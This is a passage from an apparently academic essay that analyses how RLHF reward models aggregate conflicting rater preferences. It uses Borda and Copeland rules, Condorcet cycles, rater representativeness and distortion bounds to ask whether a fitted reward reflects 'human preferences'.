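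Suppose the pool for the voting question contains A, C, D and four wordings of the summary, and raters are indifferent among the wordings. A scores 0.600 and each summary 0.583, so A overtakes the summary. Each extra wording gives A another option that it beats 60% to 40%, while the summaries only tie with one another. Extra wordings of C would not change the order of A and the summary, because both beat C by the same margin.

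Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fitted reward is sensitive to near-duplicates, using an example with three responses and three kinds of rater:

- 40% of raters prefer a to b and b to c.
- 30% prefer c to a and a to b.
- 30% prefer b to c and c to a.

The raters choose with some randomness, so response a beats b about 64% of the time, b beats c about 64%, and c beats a about 55%. If self-comparisons count as ties, the Borda totals are 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact copy of c to the pool changes the totals to 2.04 for a, 2.14 for b and 1.91 for each version of c. The winner changes from a to b because b beats c about 64% of the time, while a beats c only about 45%. The copy gives the developer no new information about the raters.

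Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who attached different importance to food, art and romance. The standard method gave the highest average reward to descriptions about romance on the original dataset, but to descriptions about art after the researchers added near-duplicates. The experiment, which used simulated raters and a deliberately unbalanced pool, shows that the effect can still occur when a neural network learns the reward. Procaccia and colleagues say it does not show how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice.

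The researchers correct for this by giving less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent each response as a point in a space and weight it by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the pool. In one illustration, three responses sit at three corners of a square, and the one at the top right has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside it raises the pair's combined weight to only about 0.42, so the other two responses lose little. In the Paris experiment, adding the near-duplicates barely changed the rewards fitted with these weights.

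The remedy requires a measure of how similar two responses are, and Halpern and colleagues note that its guarantee holds only relative to that measure. The remedy also does not remove the refusal's effect in the voting example. The refusal differs from the other three answers, so it keeps a substantial weight and can still lift the summary above A.

### Taking a majority vote first

Halpern and colleagues report that developers of prominent systems commonly collect several labels for each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward to those majority labels replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by the number of rivals it beats in a majority vote.

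Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that if each pair is labelled by majority vote and the data cover every pair, the fitted reward ranks the Condorcet winner first when there is one. After the majority vote, a response's share of the labels against each rival is either 0 or 1, so the sum of its shares is the number of rivals it beats. A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so it must come first.

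In the voting example, A wins three contests, B two, D one and C none. The fitted order is A, B, D, C, which is the majority camp's ranking. Removing the refusal no longer changes the winner. But a 51% majority now counts as much as a unanimous vote, so the rule gives no extra weight to the fact that every rater prefers the summary to the refusal.

A majority vote can also produce an order that matches no rater's ranking. Suppose three raters rank four responses as X, W, Y, Z; as W, Y, X, Z; and as W, X, Z, Y. Two of the three prefer W to X, two prefer X to Y, and two prefer Y to Z. The Copeland order is W, X, Y, Z, which none of the raters gave.

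Adding a near-duplicate response can still change the winner when majority preferences form a cycle. In the example from Procaccia and colleagues, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so each response has one victory and the Copeland rule ties them. Adding a copy of c gives b a second victory, so b wins.

### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues also defend the standard method when developers don't take a deliberate majority vote. They ask why RLHF works well in practice if it implements a rule that can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. Their answer assumes that developers collect labels so that exactly one rater compares any two distinct responses to a prompt. Different raters may label different pairs, and even a single rater may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

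Under this assumption, they prove that the fitted reward puts a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. They also prove that if the majority's choices on all pairs form a consistent ranking, the fitted reward recovers that ranking.

This result is compatible with the Borda theorem. With one label per pair, the share of labels that favour a response over a rival is either 0 or 1. The Borda score is then the number of wins divided by the number of rivals, so the Borda and Copeland orders are identical. But each "majority" is a single rater, so the Condorcet winner that the method recovers from the collected labels may differ from the Condorcet winner among all the raters.

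The difference is large in the voting example. Suppose the developer picks a rater at random for each of the six pairs. A wins all three of its comparisons with probability $0.6^3$, or 21.6%. B wins all three with probability $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 1$, or 24%. C wins all three 6.4% of the time and D never does, so there is a 48% chance that no response wins all its comparisons. Although A is the Condorcet winner among the raters, B is slightly more likely to be the Condorcet winner in the data.

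If the developer repeated this process over many similar prompts, B would win an average of 2 comparisons per prompt, A 1.8, C 1.2 and D 1. These averages are three times the original Borda scores. A reward model that treats these prompts alike combines their single labels into shares between 0 and 1, which restores the Borda order.

InstructGPT's raters ranked all the responses to a prompt, so the labels for that prompt could reproduce one rater's complete order. A reward model that memorized those labels would match that rater. But a similar new prompt would not indicate which camp's ranking applied, so the pooled shares would again determine the model's best prediction.

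Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with majority preferences "largely incidental", a result of the cost of hiring more than one rater per pair. Their theorem shows that the Borda count need not contradict the majority in a given set of labels. It is much weaker evidence that the fitted reward follows the majority of raters, and it doesn't explain why RLHF works well on prompts where raters are divided.

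### Limited reward models

Actual reward models also can't give each response an independent reward. They calculate rewards from features of the text, so a change that improves the fit for one response affects others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda result requires unrestricted rewards, and that a rule that adds up a response's weighted features cannot reproduce the Borda count.

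Such a model can even go against a unanimous preference. Suppose its only feature is how far a response leans towards A's side of the question. A has a value of 1, the summary 0 and C −1, while the refusal has a value of 0.1 because its wording slightly favours that side. In five of the six pairs, 60% of raters prefer the response that leans further towards A, which pushes the feature's weight up. In the sixth, every rater prefers the summary to the refusal, but their values are so close that this pair has little effect on the weight. The fitted weight is therefore positive, and the model scores the refusal higher than the summary.

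Halpern and colleagues describe a general version of this failure. For a wide range of loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss, a linear reward can reverse a unanimous choice for some populations of raters and sets of features. The unrestricted Bradley-Terry reward never does this, because a response that every rater prefers to another always has the higher Borda score. Large neural networks learn their features during training and are far more flexible than the one-feature model, so the example shows that this failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

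The features also determine which responses the model can tell apart, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) emphasize in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. If a model's features did not distinguish the summary from the refusal, it would have to give both the same reward. The best fit would then be about 0.31 for A, 0 for both B and D, and −0.31 for C. A would rank first even with refusals still in the pool, because the summary's wins over them could no longer raise its reward.

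The rewards are the same if the model can distinguish all four responses but raters never compare the summary with the refusal. The theorem assumes that the developer draws both responses in a pair independently from the pool, so it does not cover data in which some pairs are missing or much more common than others.

Richer features do not always make a single reward fit better. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess error into a part that comes from treating different responses as the same and a part that comes from preferences no single scale can represent. If two thirds of raters prefer a first response to a second, two thirds prefer the second to a third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first, no three numbers can reproduce all those majorities. A model with coarse features may merge two of the responses, so the conflict does not arise. A model with finer features distinguishes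 them but still has to put them on one scale. In experiments with two text encoders and three preference datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total error at an intermediate level of detail.

Given these limits, developers should not expect an actual reward model to reproduce Borda scores exactly. "Borda-like" fairly describes how the training loss combines conflicting labels, but the final order also depends on the pool, the pairs raters saw and the model's features. None of these factors gives more reason to think the order matches any rater's own. The voting example is enough to support premise 4, because the mismatch arises even with unlimited data and an unrestricted reward, the conditions most favourable to the method.

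## The preference of a group that no member holds

According to Premise 5, there is no reason to treat the Borda-like rule as representing the raters. On the group reading there is a reason, because the fitted reward expresses what the raters prefer as a group, which need not be what any member prefers.

Committees often make decisions that no member would have made alone. Suppose three members of a town committee have £90,000 to spend. One wants most of it for the library, another for the park and the third for road repairs, and they vote to give each project £30,000. This is still the committee's budget, because the members accepted a way of deciding, knew that the result would bind them, and can watch the committee act on it. So the fitted reward could still be the raters' preference as a group even if it matches none of them individually, but that depends on whether they meet similar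 conditions.

### Whether a group can prefer anything

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that groups can have attitudes. They draw on a puzzle about combining judgements. For example, three professors might agree to promote a colleague only if she is good at teaching, research and administration.

| Professor | Good at teaching? | Good at research? | Good at administration? | Promote? |
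|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, since on each of the three criteria for promotion most of the professors think the candidate qualifies, yet all of them think she should be refused. If they settle each criterion by vote and accept what follows, the committee will promote her against the judgment of every member. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes taken together, but need not match them question by question. They regard a group as an agent in its own right if it forms beliefs and goals, keeps them reasonably consistent, and acts on them.

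Raters don't form a group agent. They work separately, mostly on different pairs, and they can't notice or repair inconsistencies in the pooled record or act on the result. The developer notices and repairs inconsistencies and acts on the result, but a company's goals are not what people usually mean by "human preferences". The fitted reward can still count as the raters' preference as a group, because a ranking can represent people who don't form a group agent, just as an electorate chooses a president without holding a consistent set of beliefs.

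The economist James Buchanan doubted that groups have preferences. In "Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets" (1954), he responded to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Buchanan asked why anyone should expect a group's choices to form a consistent ranking. He argued that consistency is a standard for individuals, and that applying it to a group treats the group as if it had a mind of its own. He also saw an advantage in majorities that reverse themselves, because a minority that loses today can hope to win later.

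If Buchanan is right, "what the raters prefer as a group" is at most shorthand for the outcome of a procedure, and the group's members have to judge whether that procedure is acceptable. The fitted reward may still be acceptable, but unlike voting, it fixes one ranking and applies it to every later conversation, so the losing raters get no further vote until the developer collects new comparisons.

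The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that we can't read an election result as the will of the people, because it is partly an artefact of the voting rule. Several voting rules are defensible, and they can pick different winners from the same ballots. Whoever sets the agenda can also change the winner.

The voting example supports his view. The argument for one side (A) wins if raters vote for their favourite response, and also if they settle each pair by majority. The balanced summary (B) wins if each rater approves of their top two, since all of them approve of it. It also wins the Borda count when refusals are common enough in the comparison pool. None of these rules is plainly wrong, and the raters' rankings don't determine which to use.

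Riker's objection does not apply where the reasonable rules agree, as they do in ranking the summary above the refusal. It is also weaker where the group chose its rule in advance. The committee's budget depends on its voting rule too, but the members accepted that rule. On contested prompts, then, a ranking needs more than a formula behind it to count as a group's preference. It should at least match the preferences that every member shares, and it should not depend on accidents of the data. The people consulted should represent the group, and someone with the standing to approve the arrangement should have done so.

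### Preferences that every rater shares

A linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features, can reverse a unanimous preference, as the earlier one-feature model did. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves the general result with a two-feature construction, in which the features could be length and formality. Responses a and b are both one unit more formal than response c, and a is two units longer than c while b is one unit longer. Each response also has a near-copy, labeled a′, b′ or c′, that is slightly shorter than the original. The copy c′ is also a little more formal than c.

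Suppose 60% of raters like long answers but care far more about formality, while the other 40% want short answers and don't care about formality. All raters then prefer c′ to c, the majority because c′ is more formal and the minority because it is shorter. The two groups disagree on every other pair.

The reward is $\theta_1$ times length plus $\theta_2$ times formality. The raters split 60 to 40 over each pair drawn from a, b and c, and the best fit gives these three responses evenly spaced rewards, about 0.27 apart. Length alone can produce that spacing, so $\theta_1$ is about 0.27 and $\theta_2$ is close to zero. Since c′ is shorter than c, it gets the lower reward, even though every rater prefers it. The two responses are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, whereas changing the weights enough to correct this would worsen the fit on the disputed pairs.

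Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the published proof contains an incorrect parameter value, but that the result holds once the value is corrected. The version above avoids the problem because its first camp cares much more about formality than length.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward doesn't prevent this failure. The same proof paper shows that if the final reward must be linear, any rule that looks only at which response the majority prefers will sometimes reverse a unanimous choice. It also offers a rule that avoids the failure by filling the ranking from the top. For each place, the rule considers the responses that a linear reward can put there without overriding a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote. So the failure comes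 from how developers fit rewards, and a linear reward can avoid it when each rater's own ranking is linear.

More flexible rewards don't remove the problem in general. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that it persists for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. They explain that when raters disagree, a large reward gap that matches one group's preference increases the loss on the other group's comparisons. This limits the gaps the fit can assign. It gives them to the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences, and may leave no gap between two similar responses even when every rater prefers the same one. For linear rewards, they prove that the fit respects unanimous preferences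 when comparisons point equally often in every direction of the feature space and all have the same length, but ordinary datasets don't meet these idealized conditions.

Hollender and Kraiczy concede that a large group of raters will rarely be unanimous, and they think the condition fits better when the "voters" are a few written principles such as helpfulness and honesty. But the example doesn't require unanimity, because the fitted reward would still rank c above c′ if one rater in a hundred preferred c. Nasipuri and colleagues also found such violations outside invented examples. On a deliberation dataset with separate labels for each rater, their linear method had about 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences combined than a linear Bradley-Terry reward. That figure doesn't show how many of the violations were of unanimous preferences, or how often violations would occur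 with a large reward model that has trained features.

The promotion committee also overrode a unanimous verdict, but its members accepted the reason, which was their votes on the three criteria. There is no comparable reason for the reward model to score c above c′. It does so because of which responses happened to be in the data and which features it used.

### Whether there is a majority ranking to represent

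A fitted reward cannot represent the majority's ranking when majority preferences form a cycle, because the majority then has no ranking. Such a Condorcet cycle can arise even if each rater is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that some reward agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if there is no such cycle.

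They then ask how likely cycles are. In their setting, at least three raters each have a strict ranking of $n$ responses, and a probabilistic model generates these rankings. The model, which they call the Luce model, can make some rankings likelier than others. The case where all rankings are equally likely is a standard assumption in voting theory. The probability of at least one cycle is then at least

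$$1 - e^{-\mathrm{poly}(n)}$$

where $\mathrm{poly}(n)$ is a positive polynomial in $n$. With three raters, three responses and equally likely rankings, a cycle occurs only about 6% of the time (12 of the 216 possible combinations). As the number of responses grows, a cycle somewhere among them becomes almost certain.

A cycle among bad responses would do little harm, because the model should avoid them anyway. But Liu and colleagues also show that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as $n$ grows. The probability that one exists falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three raters, and close to $1/n$ with many. These rates hold for any Luce model whose weights stay within fixed bounds.

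This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Real raters' rankings are nothing like independent random draws from all possible rankings. Most raters prefer correct answers to wrong ones and coherent paragraphs to incoherent ones, and people who share one political opinion tend to share others. The voting example has only two rankings, so the larger camp's ranking is the majority's and no cycle can arise. The theorem shows that developers can't assume a majority ranking exists for a large set of responses, but it doesn't estimate how often real raters produce cycles.

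When majority preferences form a cycle, a single reward has to break it somewhere. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative that preserves the conflict. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in pairwise comparisons. In a cycle, it spreads its probability over several of the competing responses. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model directly on pairwise preferences, aims for the same result. Buchanan saw no reason for majorities to be consistent, so he might have considered such a mixture a more faithful record of the raters' preferences than any ranking. However, it doesn't necessarily give minorities more weight. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery picks it every time, so in the voting example it would always select a response that argues for the majority's side.

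The majority ranking in that example is coherent, but the fitted reward still departs from it. The absence of cycles therefore doesn't guarantee that the fitted reward matches what the majority wants. If the reward represents the group's preference, it must do so in some way other than matching the majority ranking.

### Why a group might want the Borda count

The strongest defence is that the Borda count, as Halpern and colleagues explain, tends towards a compromise to which no subgroup strongly objects. People who have to share one assistant could sensibly want that. In the voting example, the summary is every rater's second choice, while A is the first choice of 60% and the last choice of 40%. A rater who didn't know which camp they would belong to might well prefer a rule that selects the summary.

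But a group that adopts the Borda count to avoid divisive answers won't always avoid them. The fitted reward places C above the refusal, which nobody ranks last, because the 40% of raters who rank C first outweigh the 60% who rank it last. Once refusals are rare in the comparison pool, A overtakes the summary, even though 40% of raters still rank A last.

The effect of the pool also means that accidents in the data can change the fitted reward. Raters see pairs that a language model generated and a developer filtered, and they have no say over how often each kind of answer appears. The developer therefore has the agenda control that worried Riker, but may exercise it without realizing. A defender can reply that any Borda election depends on who is standing, and that nobody thinks this deprives a club of its choice of president. Club members, however, can see the list of candidates and nominate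 another, and raters can do neither.

The developer could fix some of this by openly settling the pool in advance or by correcting for near-duplicates. The members of a group could then reasonably choose the Borda count. But that doesn't show that any group has chosen it, and a rule people might have accepted doesn't bind them in the same way as one they did accept.

### Who the raters are

Anyone who says that a reward expresses a group's preference has to name the group. The smallest candidate is the raters. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's roughly 40 raters as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. There is little reason to care what those 40 people want collectively unless they represent others, and the term "human preferences" suggests that they represent humanity.

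Forty people would be a small sample even if OpenAI had picked them at random. If 60% of a population favours one side, a random sample of 40 will typically show support between 45% and 75%. But OpenAI used a screening test. Coyne recounts that candidates had to flag sensitive speech and rank responses, and that the company compared their answers with its researchers' own. There was a soft cut-off at 75% agreement on the flagging task. The test makes sense for finding people who will apply the researchers' standards, but it tends to screen out people who disagree with them, which defeats the purpose of sampling opinion.

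Anthropic followed a different policy for its early helpfulness and harmlessness data. Coyne notes that the company chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It banned a few who did very poor work, but didn't otherwise filter raters by their agreement over labels. This policy favors articulate people with varied interests, which may improve the data, but it doesn't produce a cross-section of any population.

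Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) showed in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that a broader pool of raters is feasible. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who scored responses from 21 language models in 8,011 conversations. The United Kingdom and United States samples each had at least 300 people and matched the country's census by age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate national studies so that the countries with the most online workers wouldn't dominate. They gave participants no guidelines about what makes a response good and linked every score to a profile of the person who gave it.

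PRISM also shows how hard it is to represent everyone. All participants spoke English and used the same online platform, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people. Including census-matched samples from Britain and America represented each country better but tilted the whole dataset towards those two countries. Kirk and colleagues also found some skew within the two samples and could only partly correct it. A reward fitted to the British sample might be said to reflect British adults, but one fitted to all 1,500 people would reflect a population that doesn't exist anywhere, whose makeup follows from the recruitment plan.

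Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how important various qualities were in a language model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. Whether a model should share the user's values averaged 54, with answers ranging widely on either side. A skewed pool of raters may therefore give much the same answer as a balanced one on the first three qualities, but the answer on shared values depends heavily on whom the developer asks.

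Better sampling improves only the input, however. Even if the 60/40 split in the voting example came from a national census, the fitted reward would still produce an order that neither camp holds. A representative pool would ensure that the data came from the right group, but the use of a Borda-like rule to combine that group's preferences would still need justification.

### When raters could have authority

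Coyne describes how a pool of raters could gain the right to decide. In his "authority model", raters' choices give the developer a reason to change the language model because of who the raters are, whether or not they are right. People with authority can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer, as a legislature does when it sets a speed limit.

A single rater has no such authority. Coyne considers the usual grounds on which one person can gain authority over others, including consent, fairness and democratic representation, and finds that none of them applies to someone simply because a company hired them to compare responses. He thinks a group can have a better claim to authority if it is random or representative and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. He takes the first condition from philosophers who argue for choosing political representatives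 by lot. Most people would object to taking orders from one stranger picked at random, but a large and representative group is easier to accept. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions are more than advice.

One objection is that the developer hires the raters, writes their instructions and decides how to combine their answers, so they can't have any authority over it. Coyne replies that organizations often create bodies that act independently of them. A government can set up an agency to supervise its own departments. This reply is convincing only if the developer doesn't interfere with the raters. An ordinary developer can remove raters whose choices it dislikes, overrule their labels, or change the data until the model behaves as it wants, and an agency treated this way would no longer be supervising the government.

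The authority model also changes what developers should ask raters. The usual question is which response is more helpful or less harmful. A rater could take that as a request for information, and raters who don't know they are being given authority can hardly be said to have exercised it. Coyne suggests questions that make the rater's power explicit, such as whether the system should be able to produce a given output at all, or how the rater, as a representative of the community, would weigh helpfulness against harm. Someone who knows that their answer will help decide what millions of people read may answer differently from someone paid to pick the better of two paragraphs.

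Authority over the labels does not by itself provide authority for the rule that combines them. Coyne treats the choice of rule as a matter of fairness and legitimacy that needs further argument. He takes majority rule as a starting point because people widely accept it as a way to settle disagreements, especially when a series of votes gives everyone a chance to be on the winning side. The fitted reward departs from majority rule in the voting example, where it ranks the summary above A even though a 60% majority prefers A. The raters never agreed to that departure, and the developer's consent can't replace theirs, because the rule overrides the raters' preferences, not the developer's.

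Coyne thinks developers may decide for themselves whether an assistant sounds excited or neutral. He recommends the authority model, which gives raters the decision, for political controversies, including whether the assistant should take a stance or decline to answer, because these choices affect the public and reasonable people disagree about them. The prompt about compulsory voting is one of these controversies, and the fitted reward is most likely to match no rater's preference on prompts of this kind.

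A developer could make the group reading true for a prompt like this one by recruiting a census-matched sample of British adults, showing them the four responses, explaining the Borda count and its rivals, letting them choose among the rules, and promising to follow the result. If they chose the Borda count and it favoured the summary, the summary would be their decision in much the same sense as the equal split was the committee's. But it would not be the preference of humanity, and its authority would come from steps that ordinary reward training leaves out. Without those steps, the group reading does not refute premise 5, because the Borda-like rule summarizes the raters' choices without making the result their preference as a group.

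## Satisfying raters' preferences on average

A town's average income is a fact about the town even if nobody earns that amount. On the average reading, the fitted reward is likewise a fact about raters, because it represents how well a response satisfies them on average. No rater needs to share the resulting ranking or to have agreed to the rule, because the rule represents people by serving them well. This would refute premise 5, but only if the fitted reward tracks average satisfaction and the labels measure something people care about.

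Economists express satisfaction as utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome. Averaging utilities assumes that a given number means the same for every person. The claim that a reward satisfies raters' preferences on average therefore depends on an assumption that their comparisons between responses can't confirm.

### A small loss for many and a large gain for a few

In the college admissions example, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest 80% as a possible share of high-income customers, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, but they don't assign utilities. Suppose the information costs each high-income customer 1 unit of utility, because it takes up space, and gives each low-income customer 20. Including it changes average utility by

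$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 20 = +3.2$$

If customers always choose the response they prefer, 80% of the labels favour leaving the information out. The fitted reward is then about 1.39 higher for the response without it. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of leaving the information out by about a million. The labels would be the same whether the grant were worth 2 units or 2,000 to a low-income student, but including the information raises the average only if the grant is worth more than 4 units.

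Siththaranjan and colleagues trace the difference to how the Borda score treats utilities. If $u(y,z)$ is the utility of response $y$ to rater $z$, and $F_z(t)$ is the share of the comparison pool that this rater values below $t$, then

$$\bar{u}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[u(y,z)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(y,z))\big]$$

Both formulas average over raters, but the Borda score compresses strong preferences because it first converts each utility into a position between 0 and 1. If a rater's utilities for the pool follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a response with utility 2 ranks above 97.7% of the pool. Raising a response's utility from 0 to 2 adds 0.477 to that rater's contribution, while raising it from 2 to 20 adds only another 0.023.

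Compression can stop a few raters with intense preferences from deciding the outcome. If 99% of raters lose 1 unit of utility from a response and 1% gain 200, the response raises average utility, so a rule that followed the average would favor it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But someone who prefers the Borda count for these reasons is appealing to fairness or safety, and has given up the claim that the reward represents average satisfaction.

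### Why comparisons cannot reveal the average

A better method of fitting the reward would not fully solve the problem, because the labels may not contain the necessary information. In the voting example, suppose every rater gives their favourite response a utility of 1 and their least favourite 0. The table shows average utilities for two populations with the same rankings. In one, everyone likes the summary (B) almost as much as their favourite and dislikes the refusal (D). In the other, everyone considers both middling.

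| Response | B worth 0.9, D worth 0.1 | B worth 0.55, D worth 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The average order is B, A, C, D in the first population and A, B, D, C in the second. If raters always follow their rankings, both populations produce the same labels. With all four responses equally common in the pool, the fitted reward orders them B, A, C, D, which matches the average order in the first population but not the second. Any other method fitted to these labels would also have to give both populations the same order.

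Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.4 that, for any deterministic method of learning a reward from comparisons, there is some population of raters for which the reward does not rank responses by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. They conclude that developers should not treat learned rewards as average utilities.

In the second population, a majority agrees with the average on every pair, yet the fitted reward still gives a different order, which illustrates another of their results. The theorem rules out a guarantee that the method works for every population, but it can still succeed for particular ones, such as those where raters' deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed.

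The theorem would not apply if raters gave numbers instead of choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression on reported utilities recovers their average even when the rater's identity is hidden. But raters would have to use the scale in the same way, and the PRISM scores show that even one person may not use it consistently.

### How much satisfaction a method can lose

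A reward that ranks some responses wrongly could still lead to responses that satisfy people nearly as well as the best ones. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. In their model each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$$

where $\beta$ is choice sharpness, meaning how reliably a user picks the response with the higher utility. At $\beta = 5$, a user picks a response with a lead of 0.2 about 73% of the time and one with a lead of 1 more than 99% of the time. Each user follows the Bradley-Terry model, but users can have different utilities, so the pooled choices need not follow it.

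Wavering helps here because people waver more when they care less. On this scale, including the grant information could be worth 1 to a low-income customer, and leaving it out could be worth 0.05 to a high-income one. At $\beta = 5$, high-income customers choose the response without the information only 56% of the time, while low-income customers almost always choose the one with it. Customers then choose the response with the information in about 55% of all comparisons, so the fitted reward favours including it. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 10, high-income customers choose consistently enough to reverse the result.

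Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a method delivers. A method with a distortion of 1 always does as well as possible, and one with a distortion of 5 may deliver only a fifth of what it could. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

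for a large set of responses, even with unlimited users. At $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.53.

The limit comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steepest at zero and flattens as the difference in utility grows. Many weak preferences can therefore produce up to 2.53 times as many extra votes as the same total utility concentrated in a few strong ones. Suppose 11.2% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value it at 0 and each of the others at 0.05. At $\beta = 5$, every comparison splits evenly, so a developer can only guess which response is special, even though its average utility is 0.112 and that of each other response is 0.044.

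Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit exactly, because its mix of responses at least ties with the permitted mix that has the highest average utility. At $\beta = 5$, this guarantees at least $1/2.53$, or about 39%, of that mix's average utility.

The fitted reward has a weaker guarantee. If nothing limits how far training can move the model, RLHF ends up with the response that has the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of this outcome is at most $D(\beta)^2$, and at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) lowered the upper bound to $2D(\beta)$ for a Borda count that gives every candidate equal weight. At $\beta = 5$, this reduces the bound from 6.42 to 5.07, so the winner has at least about 20% of the best average utility.

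Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound for the Copeland rule, so taking a majority vote on each pair first doesn't improve the known guarantee. Choosing the response that the largest number of people rank first does much worse, because its distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$ until the number of responses limits it. By this standard the Borda count is a fairly good voting rule, but a guarantee of 20% is weak evidence that people are well satisfied.

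### When the model must stay near its starting point

The penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point can make the loss much larger, as Gölz and colleagues show. Suppose a full, a partial and a niche answer are the only responses to a prompt. At $\beta = 5$, consider these utilities:

| Share of users | Full answer | Partial answer | Niche answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
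| 3% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the full answer makes up 99% of the comparison pool. The fitted reward for each of the other two answers then depends almost entirely on how often that answer beats the full answer. The niche answer does so 3.6% of the time and the partial answer 3.2%, so the niche answer gets the higher reward, even though the partial answer beats it in 71% of direct comparisons.

This mistake is harmless if the model can give the full answer, which has the highest reward. But suppose the model almost never gave the full answer before training, and the penalty keeps that answer rare. Training then moves the model towards the niche answer rather than the other remaining one. Average utility is 0.03 instead of 0.194, which is about 6.5 times lower and already exceeds the 5.07 bound on the loss for free movement.

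Gölz and colleagues use a sequence of such examples to prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Direct Preference Optimization has the same distortion in their model. If the developer draws the two responses in a pair in a correlated way, no function of $\beta$ bounds RLHF's distortion. Nash learning keeps its bound of $D(\beta)$ in all these cases because it compares the mixes that the model is allowed to produce.

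The exponential result depends on the pool differing greatly from the model's own output. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue that this mismatch causes the exponential loss and that RLHF can avoid it. They study RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps rewards within a fixed range. Let $K$ be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the preference data and its frequency in the starting model's output. In a representative case, the distortion is of order $\beta K$, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the two sets of frequencies match, it is of order $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant.

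The two papers are compatible. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the frequencies match, and their exponential example needs an extreme mismatch. If the starting model produced the full answer once in a million responses, $K$ would be at least 13.8. A developer who samples the pool from the model they are about to train avoids most of this problem, but one who reuses an old preference dataset or someone else's reward model, as in *Rufus-Air*, may not.

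### From worst cases to typical ones

These bounds all describe the worst-case population, which may be very different from real users. The ratio also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale, while people's choices depend only on differences in utility. In the scaled grant example, leaving the information out cuts average utility from 0.2 to 0.04, a ratio of 5. Suppose instead that both responses contain other advice worth 0.5 to everyone, that the grant information adds 0.5 for low-income customers, and that leaving it out adds 0.025 for high-income ones. The averages are then 0.6 and 0.52, a ratio of 1.15. Large distortions require the chosen response to be nearly worthless to most people, which is unusual for competent answers to ordinary requests.

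Measurements on human ratings support the same conclusion. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. They treated the rescaled ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person in the training data, and tested the results on other people's ratings. The simulated choices always matched the ratings, and in that case the theoretical bound on distortion is infinite. Even so, Nash learning had an average distortion of only 1.28 in whichever of six groups fared worst.

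This is encouraging for the average reading, but coffee is an easy case. It had only four options, and the researchers kept both the learned mix and the best mix close to an even split, which limits how large the loss could be. They also didn't test a fitted Bradley-Terry reward.

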